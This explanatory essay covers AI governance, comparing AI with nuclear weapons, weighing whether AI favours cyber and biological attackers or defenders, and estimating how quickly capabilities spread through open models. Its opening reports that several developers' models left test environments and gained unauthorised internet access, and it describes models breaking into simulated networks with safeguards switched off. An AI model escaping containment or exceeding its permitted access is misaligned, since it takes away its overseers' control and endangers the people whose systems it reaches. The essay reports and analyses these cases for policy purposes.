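The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 showed everyone what nuclear weapons could do, while the danger from AI is still abstract to most people. LaRoche and Panda note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all reported models leaving their test environments and getting unauthorised access to the internet, which alarmed officials in Washington. But the incidents caused no large-scale damage and were remote from ordinary life, so they probably won't create lasting political pressure for oversight.

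This difference matters most for agreed limits, which need governments and voters to accept intrusive inspections for many years. It also affects deterrence, because a state that doubts the danger may not believe that a rival would risk war over a training run. The difference does not weaken the technical methods of verification and export control, and governments can adopt some of them without much public attention.

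The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force almost 25 years after Hiroshima, so the shock of the bombing was not enough by itself to bring it about. Zaidi and Dafoe, in another study that Hatz reviews, describe 1944 to 1951 as a period when leaders seriously considered proposals that would normally have looked naive, including giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world. The shock made leaders willing to discuss these proposals, but the Baruch Plan still failed. LaRoche and Panda don't recommend waiting for a similar shock from AI.

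### How researchers use the comparison

Researchers have often looked to nuclear history for limited lessons rather than a complete model. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on it for lessons about AI. The works cover the early years of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and safety rules within one country. Most of the works on an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency stress that the original would fit AI poorly.

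Hatz finds that the comparison serves three purposes that don't require AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely. It gives researchers concepts, such as stability and deterrence, for describing how a rivalry works, including where AI departs from the nuclear case. For example, a model by Stafford and colleagues combines the nuclear security dilemma with features of a patent race. In that model, spending on safety can increase risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

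Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers shouldn't leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system. He argued that even with wartime security, enough ideas would leak to keep rivals close behind, leaving little time for safety. This lesson is more relevant to AI because model weights are easy to copy, so a difference between the technologies can strengthen an argument from nuclear history.

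The remaining purpose of the nuclear comparison is to make ambitious ideas respectable. Officials proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear work in 1946, so researchers can propose something similar for chips without seeming absurd. Critics have most reason to worry about this use of the comparison, because the same history has also made a new Manhattan Project respectable.

Hatz's review is good evidence of how researchers use the nuclear comparison, but weaker evidence for her finding that the comparison is useful. She included only works that used a nuclear case or theory to draw lessons for AI, which leaves out most people who had concluded that there were few lessons to draw.

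### What a partial analogy can still do

Defenders of the comparison can accept every difference the critics list and still use the comparison to choose institutions. Baker, in a study of nuclear arms control that Hatz reviews, argues that verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear ones if states concentrate on chips and prepare the methods in advance. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, accept that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states can write rules and, as their title suggests, want arms control to start earlier.

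In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, uses private ownership as an argument for the comparison. He points out that the law forbids companies to own nuclear weapons but allows a company to build a technology that its own chief executive calls comparably dangerous. He exaggerates when he says that governments ask nothing of such companies, but his question is fair. If the danger is similar, the fact that companies developed AI first is a weak reason to leave them in charge of it.

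Nuclear power may be a better guide than nuclear weapons for some of this work. Companies run many reactors, the public benefits from them, and a regulator decides whether they may operate. Wasil and colleagues, also in Hatz's review, would apply a nuclear safety principle to AI by requiring developers to show that certain risks are below preset limits. Regulators would first need a reliable way to measure those risks, and they have much less experience with AI failures than with reactor faults.

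### What the critics would do instead

LaRoche and Panda think that governing AI at home, before aiming for international frameworks, is the harder and more urgent task, as they say it was with nuclear weapons. Gibbons wants binding oversight of every company involved because she doesn't think corporate goodwill is a sound policy. In the near term, she would require more secure sandboxes. She also thinks governments may need to delay the public release of more capable models and strictly limit the use of AI to improve itself. AI Frontiers favours practical rules tailored to particular sectors, such as healthcare and banking.

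Rules for each sector would do little about a model that nobody has deployed yet, such as one that escapes during testing. Gibbons's measures deal with that problem more directly, and they don't depend on whether AI resembles a bomb. Some still draw on nuclear practice, since surety is her standard for a well-controlled model. Panda and James McKeon likewise think the comparison is still useful for verification, and they propose an expert exchange on it.

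Starting at home has a weakness, because domestic rules don't bind a rival. American companies would object to limits that Chinese companies did not share, and a government that feared falling behind might agree with them. But a government could not carry out an agreement to declare large training runs unless it could make its own companies report them, so it would need much of the same domestic law before it could offer a rival a commitment worth verifying.

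## Does advanced AI favour attackers or defenders?

Disagreements about restricting AI often begin with whether it helps attackers or defenders more. No single answer covers a break-in at a bank, an engineered outbreak and a war between great powers. Software is the easiest case to study because it has a simple mathematical model and, since 2026, a fair amount of evidence.

### A race to find flaws

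In their 2019 paper, Garfinkel and Dafoe imagined an attacker and a defender searching the same system for flaws. The attacker gains a zero-day each time it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. N is the number of flaws in the system, A is the attacker's effort, D is the defender's effort, and S is the number of zero-days the attacker ends up with. One unit of effort finds one flaw on average, until there are none left. The expected number of zero-days is then

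E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, the smaller of N and A. The rest of the formula is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Multiplying the two is correct only if the sides search independently, so that one side finding a flaw doesn't change the probability that the other has found it. Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that no new flaws appear during the search.

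The table describes a system with ten flaws. The last column gives the cost ratio, which is the attacker's effort divided by the defender's, so a high number means defence is strong.

| Defender's effort | Zero-days for an attacker who makes the same effort | Effort an attacker needs to expect one zero-day | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5 | 0.63 |
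| 10 | 0 | No effort is enough | None |

When each side makes an effort of 2, the defender finds only a fifth of the flaws, so most of those the attacker finds are unknown to the defender. As both sides increase their effort, the attacker at first finds more flaws that the defender has missed. When both efforts reach 8, the attacker finds eight flaws, but the defender already knows about most of them. Equal growth in effort therefore helps the attacker until each side can find half the flaws, and helps the defender after that. An attacker who makes three times the defender's effort does better, with 6.7 zero-days at the peak, but still has none once the defender has found all ten flaws.

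In the model, better tools have the same effect as more effort. So an AI that finds flaws easily could help attackers at first and defenders later, even if both sides have it from the start.

How soon the advantage passes to defenders depends on how many flaws there are. In a system with 1,000 flaws, raising both sides' effort from 10 to 100 raises the attacker's expected zero-days from 9.9 to 90, and the number starts to fall only when each side's effort passes 500. In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Withers (2025) considers the supply of flaws in complex software effectively inexhaustible as long as people write software as they do now. If he is right, defenders may never reach the turning point by searching alone. They would also have to find flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

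AI may also help defenders by making the two searches less independent, since both sides may find similar flaws if they use similar models. With an effort of 5 each, the attacker's 2.5 zero-days would fall to none if both sides found the same five flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the best study of rediscovery at the time supported the view that attackers rarely find the flaws defenders do, though not conclusively. That study dealt with human searchers. Garfinkel and Dafoe concluded that the short-run effect of automation was ambiguous.

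### When more effort on both sides favours defence

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a point of attack must be able to stop attacks there, as happens when someone finds and removes a flaw. With enough spending, the defender must be able to cover every point. At lower spending, there must be gaps the attacker can exploit. Finally, the whole attack must fail if it fails at every point, and achieve something if it succeeds at any point.

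Ground invasions can meet these conditions. Suppose a front has ten points, each with room for one unit of attacking troops, and the attacker loses two soldiers for each defending soldier it meets. If each side has two units, the defender, who doesn't know where the attack will come, spreads its troops evenly, with 0.2 units at each point. The attacker sends a full unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 at each, and gets 1.2 units through. If each side has four units, only 0.8 get through, and if each has five, none do. In 1944 the Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so German forces had to guard several possible sites, and the Allies exploited this thin defence in Normandy.

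When missiles attack a ship, adding more missiles and interceptors probably keeps helping the attacker. Suppose the ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of hitting. On average, a quarter of the missiles get past, which means 2.5 out of 10 or 25 out of 100. The ship can't solve this by filling the sky with interceptors, because they would get in each other's way. Drones can hover and coordinate, so a defender might be able to fill the air around a target with them, but Garfinkel and Dafoe regard this as far from certain.

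### Flaws that nobody fixes

In the software model, a flaw stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, somebody first has to write a patch and somebody else has to install it. Garfinkel and Dafoe did not calculate what happens when repairs fail to keep up, but their formula can easily be adapted to illustrate it. The table again assumes ten flaws and equal effort, and counts every unfixed flaw the attacker finds, including those the defender knows about.

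| Effort by each side | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | If it fixes three-quarters | If it fixes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |

If the defender fixes only half the flaws it finds, the attacker gains from every increase in effort, so the phase that favours defence disappears. If the defender fixes three-quarters, that phase comes later and still leaves the attacker with 2.5 usable flaws. Better searching helps defenders in the end only if they can also fix most of what they find.

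To succeed, an attacker with a usable flaw must still choose a target, get in, stay in and avoid being caught, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out.

AI can make patch lag more dangerous, even if the lag stays the same, by helping attackers exploit flaws sooner. Suppose operators take 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 20 days to write a program that exploits the flaw. The systems are exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, exposure rises to 29 days, and operators would have to patch within 11 days to bring it back down to 10.

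*When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) treats repairs as a queue in an organisation where new flaws keep appearing and staff get worse at sorting urgent reports from trivial ones when they have too many. If the staff can fix 80 flaws a month and get 100 reports, the backlog grows by 20 a month. With 300 reports, it grows by at least 220. A reported flaw waiting for repair is no more dangerous than an undiscovered one unless someone else finds or leaks it, but a serious flaw may wait behind hundreds that don't matter. The paper therefore recommends faster repair, better priorities and fewer connections between systems. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), which also treats repairs as a queue, warns that defenders who greatly improve their patching can still fall behind if attackers' activity grows faster than defenders' ability to find flaws.

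### More flaws on record, and few of them exploited

By mid-November 2026, public records listed more than 100,000 new software flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent.

If attackers exploit a steady share of known flaws, they exploit more flaws as the total grows. At 1.4 per cent, they would exploit 700 out of 50,000 and 1,400 out of 100,000. But the records include only flaws that people have found, so the increase doesn't mean that software got twice as bad in a year. They also don't measure how much damage each exploited flaw did, and they leave out attacks that nobody noticed.

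*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides better evidence on cause and effect. It studies large American firms that got early access to Anthropic's Mythos model through Project Glasswing. Compared with Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model, the American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers who had worked only on the American firms' products reported 57 per cent fewer flaws in them and about two and a half times as many in other firms' code. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached firms without the model.

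Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4 per cent of these firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. (This matches VulnCheck's figure by coincidence, as the two cover different groups and periods.) The share then fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in flaws that attackers were already exploiting when the firms disclosed them. Mosk takes this as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did.

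That is plausible, but some of the fall may reflect the larger number of disclosed flaws. If firms disclose 1,000 flaws and attackers exploit 14, the share is 1.4 per cent. If firms then disclose 2,000 and attackers still exploit 14, the share halves. In Mosk's data the number of exploited flaws did not change. The study is therefore stronger evidence that publishing more flaws did not help attackers than that attackers did less harm. It also can't show whether users installed the patches. Mosk cites research which found that a zero-day stays unpatched for a median of 9 days and an average of 34 after someone detects an attack on it.

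A scare over PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, shows how closely matched attackers and defenders can be. Security researchers found two critical flaws in it with the help of OpenAI and Google models, and its developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. News of the flaws had leaked early. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because they feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no reports of mass exploitation.

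Defenders seem to have won the first few days of that race, though doing so meant restricting their own websites. Five days is too short to show what happened to site owners who patch slowly. This is also a single case, and an unusually famous one that many owners will have heard about.

### Breaking into a simulated company

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures attacking ability more directly, by having models attack simulated company networks. It expected that no model released in 2026 would break into the hardest network, Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had done so.

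The network belonged to a fictional company doing sensitive research. It had separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and a special workstation for administrators. The models had to gain control of the research area. AISI gave them no hints and had not planted a route for them to find. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's median time as 15.4 hours and its median cost as $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

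At that price, an attacker could try 100 such networks for less than $17,000. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. AISI had also turned off an important Windows protection that didn't work well in the simulation, and a setup error let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the network's outer computers. The test therefore measures only the attacker's side of the cost ratio, against a network with no active defence.

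An active defender might make a large difference. The security company Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evading detection, which AISI's test left out, it scored 52 per cent, barely above the older model's 51. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

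The British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) took a similar view. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation or get past a capable security team. But he thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

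Defenders can use the same abilities. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud systems, and found and fixed several. In a pilot, the NCSC used frontier AI to search government code and found hundreds of possible problems.

*Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI agents attacked and defended the same systems in 23 contests. The defenders patched 54.3 per cent of the flaws, while the attackers gained a first foothold in 28.3 per cent of cases. When the researchers required defenders to keep the systems running and prevent every intrusion, as a real hospital would need, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though 23 contests are too few to prove that the sides were equal. The experiment shows that the result depends heavily on what counts as a successful defence.

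### Attacks on neglected systems

The NCSC reported in late November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Some victims lost services, and attackers got into the systems of others, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers used tools that security testers had developed to check defences, in some cases with cheap open models.

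UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* explains that the attackers' tools looked for systems exposed to the internet, tried lists of weak passwords and abused the connections that programs use to exchange data. These weaknesses might once have gone unnoticed for years, but the tools can find them in minutes. The attackers did not need zero-days, and the article says they weren't using known, unpatched flaws either.

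Unlike AISI's test, the NCSC's evidence covers real attacks, but it comes from incidents that victims noticed and reported. It can't show how many similar attacks failed, so it can't give a success rate. Some of the rise may also be due to investigators getting better at recognising AI tools.

The centre's annual review for the year to August similarly found that most successful attacks exploited known flaws, weak login details or people's willingness to trust a message, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The centre received 1,831 reports of attacks and judged 80 of them nationally significant. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations began through a public-facing application, a phishing message, a misused valid account or a remote-access service.

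Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula concerns unknown flaws, so it barely applies to such attacks. Their broader argument still applies if each weak password or exposed system counts as a point of attack. A company can find all of these, and the remedies are old and fairly cheap. Defence could therefore have the advantage, but many organisations have not fixed these weaknesses, and AI makes it much cheaper for criminals to find those organisations.

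The same technology seems to have helped large software firms and hurt organisations with neglected systems. Averaging these effects would hide where government help would do the most good, which is the most useful fact for a government to know. For example, a programme that found another 10,000 flaws in web browsers would not help a council that still uses default passwords.

### Reasons the advantage could move to attackers

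Withers thought in September 2025 that AI had helped defenders on balance. AI can watch a whole network at once and respond as fast as an automated attack. He gave three reasons why this might change, and spent more space on them than on the defensive benefits because a shift would be so disruptive. He did not claim that the evidence for a shift was stronger.

The first is the cost of running the best models. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run once it is written, while frontier models do better the longer they run, and every hour costs money. Suppose a thorough search costs $1,000 per system. A company with 1,000 systems must spend $1 million to check them all, while an attacker can search ten of them for $10,000. Withers notes that the price of a given level of ability has been falling at least tenfold a year, but this doesn't remove the problem if attackers always use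 the newest and most expensive model.

The problem is smaller where many defenders share the same software. A firm that searches its browser for flaws once can send the patch to every user, so the search costs very little per user. AISI's result also suggests that the cost of searching is not yet the main obstacle, because a company could have a small network tested for about $168 a run. It might need many runs, since closing one route leaves others open, but even 50 would cost only $8,400. Repairs and staff would probably cost far more.

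Withers also worries about AI that carries out a cyberattack from beginning to end. Until now, sophisticated attacks have taken months of preparation and thousands of hours of work, which makes them hard to time. He thinks this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If AI could find a target and break in within hours, an army could use cyberattacks much more easily to support an invasion. Both sides might also respond faster than their leaders could negotiate.

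This concerns states more than criminals, and AISI's test makes it more pressing. When Withers wrote, OpenAI's models could solve only an easy simulated network and needed help with the others. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15 hours, which would be short enough for a military campaign. A real operation would also have to choose the right target, get past active defenders and cause the intended effect.

AI that works independently inside a network would also be harder to catch. Human attackers usually send instructions from outside, and defenders can detect or block this traffic. Investigators used it to find out how far Russia's compromise of the American software company SolarWinds had spread. An AI agent that made its own decisions would need to communicate less, or perhaps not at all.

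Withers's remaining reason is that mistakes harm defenders more than attackers. A criminal whose AI crashes a stranger's computer can try another one, whereas a hospital whose AI wrongly shuts down a server may have to cancel operations. Dave Chismon, who heads the NCSC's work on system architecture, makes the same point in ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. He expects automated defence to struggle to keep up with AI-enabled attacks unless organisations change their approach. He suggests automating the lowest-risk actions first, such as giving advice to a person, and doing more research on how to prove that an action is safe.

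This may be the most durable of the three advantages, because it doesn't depend on prices or on what the next model can do. But defenders can reduce it, for example with tested backups and spare systems, which make a wrong automated decision much less damaging.

### Biology

There is far less evidence about biological attacks, and nobody can run an equivalent of AISI's test on a real population. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offence already has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, but a single study is weak support for so important a claim. The report also leaves open how governments could steer the balance towards defence.

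Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, but their conditions help explain why pathogens are harder to defend against than software attacks. A good vaccine can stop a particular disease, much as a patch removes a particular flaw. But there are many possible diseases, and most vaccines protect against only one or a few. Making and storing a vaccine against everything an attacker might use would be impossibly expensive, so defenders who rely on specific countermeasures will always leave gaps.

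Countermeasures also lag behind, because AI can do little to speed up vaccine trials and manufacturing. Attackers face physical obstacles too, such as obtaining materials and laboratory skill, but on a much smaller scale. Improving both sides' knowledge equally could therefore help attackers more.

Delay is dangerous because infections multiply. Suppose health officials notice an outbreak when 100 people have the disease, the number of infections doubles every week, and a vaccine arrives after 14 weeks, far sooner than the first Covid-19 vaccines did. By then about 1.6 million people have the disease. If masks, clean air and isolation lengthen the doubling time to two weeks, only 12,800 do. Real outbreaks don't grow so regularly, but slowing the spread early can save more people than a somewhat faster vaccine.

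Masks and clean air don't depend on AI, and they work against many airborne diseases even if no one knows in advance which one will appear. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, they cover many points of attack at once. Toner recommends stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks and checking orders for DNA, which don't depend on AI either. Unlike the other measures, the DNA checks can stop an attack before it starts.

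None of these measures gives complete protection. People get tired of wearing masks, air filters do nothing against diseases that spread through food, and an attacker may find a supplier that doesn't check its customers. But a government would want them for natural epidemics whether or not AI favours offence, which makes them a safer investment than a defence that is useful only if one forecast about AI is correct.

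### Why an even balance could be the worst one for states

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that a shift towards attackers is not always bad in wars between states. In their model, two equal states choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, worst when neither offence nor defence is favoured, and somewhat better again when offence has a large advantage, so a graph of their welfare against offensive advantage is U-shaped.

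The left side of the U is the familiar part. When defence is strong, a state can deter its rival with few arms. As attacking gets easier, both states have to spend more to keep the peace, and eventually deterrence fails.

Once war is the expected outcome, further offensive advantage makes it cheaper. States spend less on arms, because extra weapons matter most when the sides are otherwise evenly matched. If attacking is a huge advantage, being the attacker matters more than having a slightly larger army. Wars are also shorter. The model treats a war as a series of operations, each of which may end in stalemate. If offence has a 10:1 advantage, the chance of stalemate is 1 in 11, and a war takes 1.1 operations on average. It takes 2 at an even balance and 11 if defence has a 10:1 advantage.

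Bressler and colleagues compare two of Napoleon's campaigns. In 1805 he invaded Austria with 210,000 men, across terrain that suited a fast attack, and occupied Vienna in just over two months. In 1812 he invaded Russia, where distance and poor roads favoured defence, and lost most of his army, although it was the largest Europe had ever seen and he had spent half a year preparing it.

The right side of the U also depends on what happens after the war, when the winner takes over the loser and no longer needs an army to guard against it. Japan's long civil wars, for example, ended around 1600, when better armies and siege guns allowed a few warlords to unite the country, and more than two centuries of peace followed. The model averages the results for two states that might each win, and the loser gets nothing, so people in a conquered country might not see the outcome as an improvement.

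The result holds only if winning a war is worth its cost. In the model, victory gives a state the half of the disputed issues it would not have got in peace, plus the future value of ruling its rival. Suppose the disputed issues are worth 0.4 of a state's yearly resources, and ruling the rival is worth 0.5, which the state discounts to 0.45 because the benefit comes later. Victory is then worth 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. If war costs more than that, neither state attacks, however easy it would be to win.

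Bressler and colleagues think nuclear weapons may put many countries in this position. If so, AI that made cyberattacks or conventional attacks easier would not by itself make war worthwhile for the United States or China. AI that protected one of them from nuclear retaliation would be much more dangerous, because that country would suffer less from a war. The model leaves out accidental nuclear war. Leaders have also often expected short wars and got long ones. Even if a strong offensive advantage is better than an even balance, no government could safely aim for it.

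The upturn does not apply to terrorists. It depends on two states that can both attack, both save money when arms matter less, and become one country after a decisive war. A terrorist group that releases a virus does not take over the government and end the conflict, and a government that destroys one group may face another the next year. Easier attacks mean more deaths, or more spending to prevent them. The upturn does not apply to ransomware gangs either, because they want their victims to survive and pay.

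## How long can an AI capability be kept from spreading?

When a capability favours attackers, as AI may in biology, defenders benefit from every month before attackers get it. How long they have depends on how quickly the capability gets cheaper, and on whether someone publishes, steals or copies a model before attackers can afford to develop their own.

### Wider access and a moving frontier

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms. More people can afford to train a model with a given capability (the access effect), and every developer gets more from the same budget (the performance effect). The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach new capabilities first.

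Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to reach today and the cost falls tenfold a year. A company with $10 million to spend will reach it in two years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 in five. But a leading developer that still spends $1 billion two years from now will get what $100 billion would buy today, so it may well have new capabilities that the company can't match. Leading developers have also raised their budgets. Training GPT-3 in 2020 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later.

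This lead protects defenders if they can use the better model to do lasting work, such as patching software, before the capability spreads. It helps much less when an attack is easier to design than a remedy. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable model of proteins may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design.

A lead also shrinks near a performance ceiling, where better models are hardly more useful. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy, which left the leaders little room to improve while others caught up. The same could happen with a dangerous skill. If a model can already give complete and correct instructions for making a known virus, a better model can't improve on them much. Defenders may still have more chips to run more copies of their model, which would help them search code for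 flaws but not manufacture a vaccine.

Defenders have the largest lead over individuals and a much smaller one over wealthy states. They must also be able to use that lead. An AI that protects a hospital's network needs access to that network, which the hospital may reasonably hesitate to grant. If the most capable models turn out to be hard to control, using them for defence could itself be dangerous.

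### How fast costs fall

In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. If the cost of training a model with some capability started at $100 million and fell at that rate, it would be $7.7 million after one year, about $600,000 after two and about $45,000 after three.

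The rate at which costs fall varies a great deal between tests. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, whereas a rate of 13-fold a year would give about 47-fold over 18 months. An older estimate by Epoch AI ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower rate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and attributes about 3-fold a year to better algorithms.

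These figures are all for the cost of running a model, not training one. Training costs fell much more slowly in two examples from Pilz and colleagues' paper. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In 2022, two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed it could match that model for a tenth of the original price. The table applies each rate to the same imaginary $100 million model.

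| Basis for the rate | Yearly fall in cost | Cost after two years | Time until it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model (Epoch AI, 2026) | 13-fold | $0.6 million | 2.7 years |
| Training an image classifier, 2017–21 | 3.8-fold | $7.1 million | 5.2 years |
| Matching GPT-3, 2020–22 | 3.2-fold | $10 million | 6 years |

The training examples are old, and costs may be falling faster now. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability falls several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more, but calls the existing estimates incredibly uncertain. Planning on either the top or the bottom row of the table would be unwise.

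Benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure of dangerous skills. Developers often make cheap models by distillation, which means training them on the answers of larger models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* explains that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks but seem more brittle in general. Models below a certain size may never be good at long, independent tasks. A cheap model could therefore match an expensive one on virology questions long before it could help a novice whose experiment had gone wrong.

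Kaplan, of Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains in capabilities. He also said outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute went into training Claude models. If he is right, much of a developer's lead is know-how, which can leak. A rival that learns the methods may also need fewer chips than governments have assumed.

However, Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need it to try out ideas, most of which presumably fail. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Copying a discovery is probably much cheaper than making it, so a chip shortage should hinder a country that wants to lead more than it hinders one that is content to follow.

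### How far open models trail the frontier

In 2024 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones, according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*. Nearly all the estimates from 2026 give a shorter lag, though they differ in what they measure.

The latest estimate comes from Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who has tracked releases up to December 2026. For each open model, he counted the days since a closed model first reached the same score on a fixed index, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (in Japanese). Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compared the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

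Other estimates concern hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which is from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined the same two models and published its GLM-5.2 results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability to place the newer GLM-5.3.

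| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, several fields | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
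| Raschka, December 2026 | Open models at release, general index | Mostly 2 to 6 months |

The hacking estimates differ partly because the tests use attacks of different lengths. On short tasks, AISI found GLM-5.2 level with closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it was almost seven months behind. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks, but that test more closely resembles a real attack.

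AISI's estimate of the lag had narrowed from a range of 6 to 10 months in 2025, but it may not keep narrowing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the general gap reopened in 2025 after briefly closing the year before. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that in May 2026 CAISI thought the gap between American and Chinese models was widening, while an independent index showed it holding fairly steady.

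These lags apply to people who can run the best open models, and few can do so on their own equipment. Kimi K3's weights are about 1.56 terabytes, and running it requires at least eight of Nvidia's most advanced chips. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the leader, while the best that fits on one server scored 10 points below. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* finds that models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. Criminals who want to keep everything on a home computer may therefore have to wait longer than those willing to rent a server.

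### Five routes of spread

Attackers get a capability through whichever route becomes available first. Suppose a developer will publish a comparable model after 5 months, a thief would get the weights after 12, and a small group could train its own model after 36. Better security alone would not delay attackers, because publication comes before theft. Preventing publication would delay them by 7 months, and preventing both publication and theft would delay them by 31.

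Open release is currently the fastest way for an AI capability to reach most people. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that on 14 August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards because the model was so good at hacking. Less than five months after Anthropic's announcement, anyone could download a model with similar ability on at least one test. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reported Anthropic's finding that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos.

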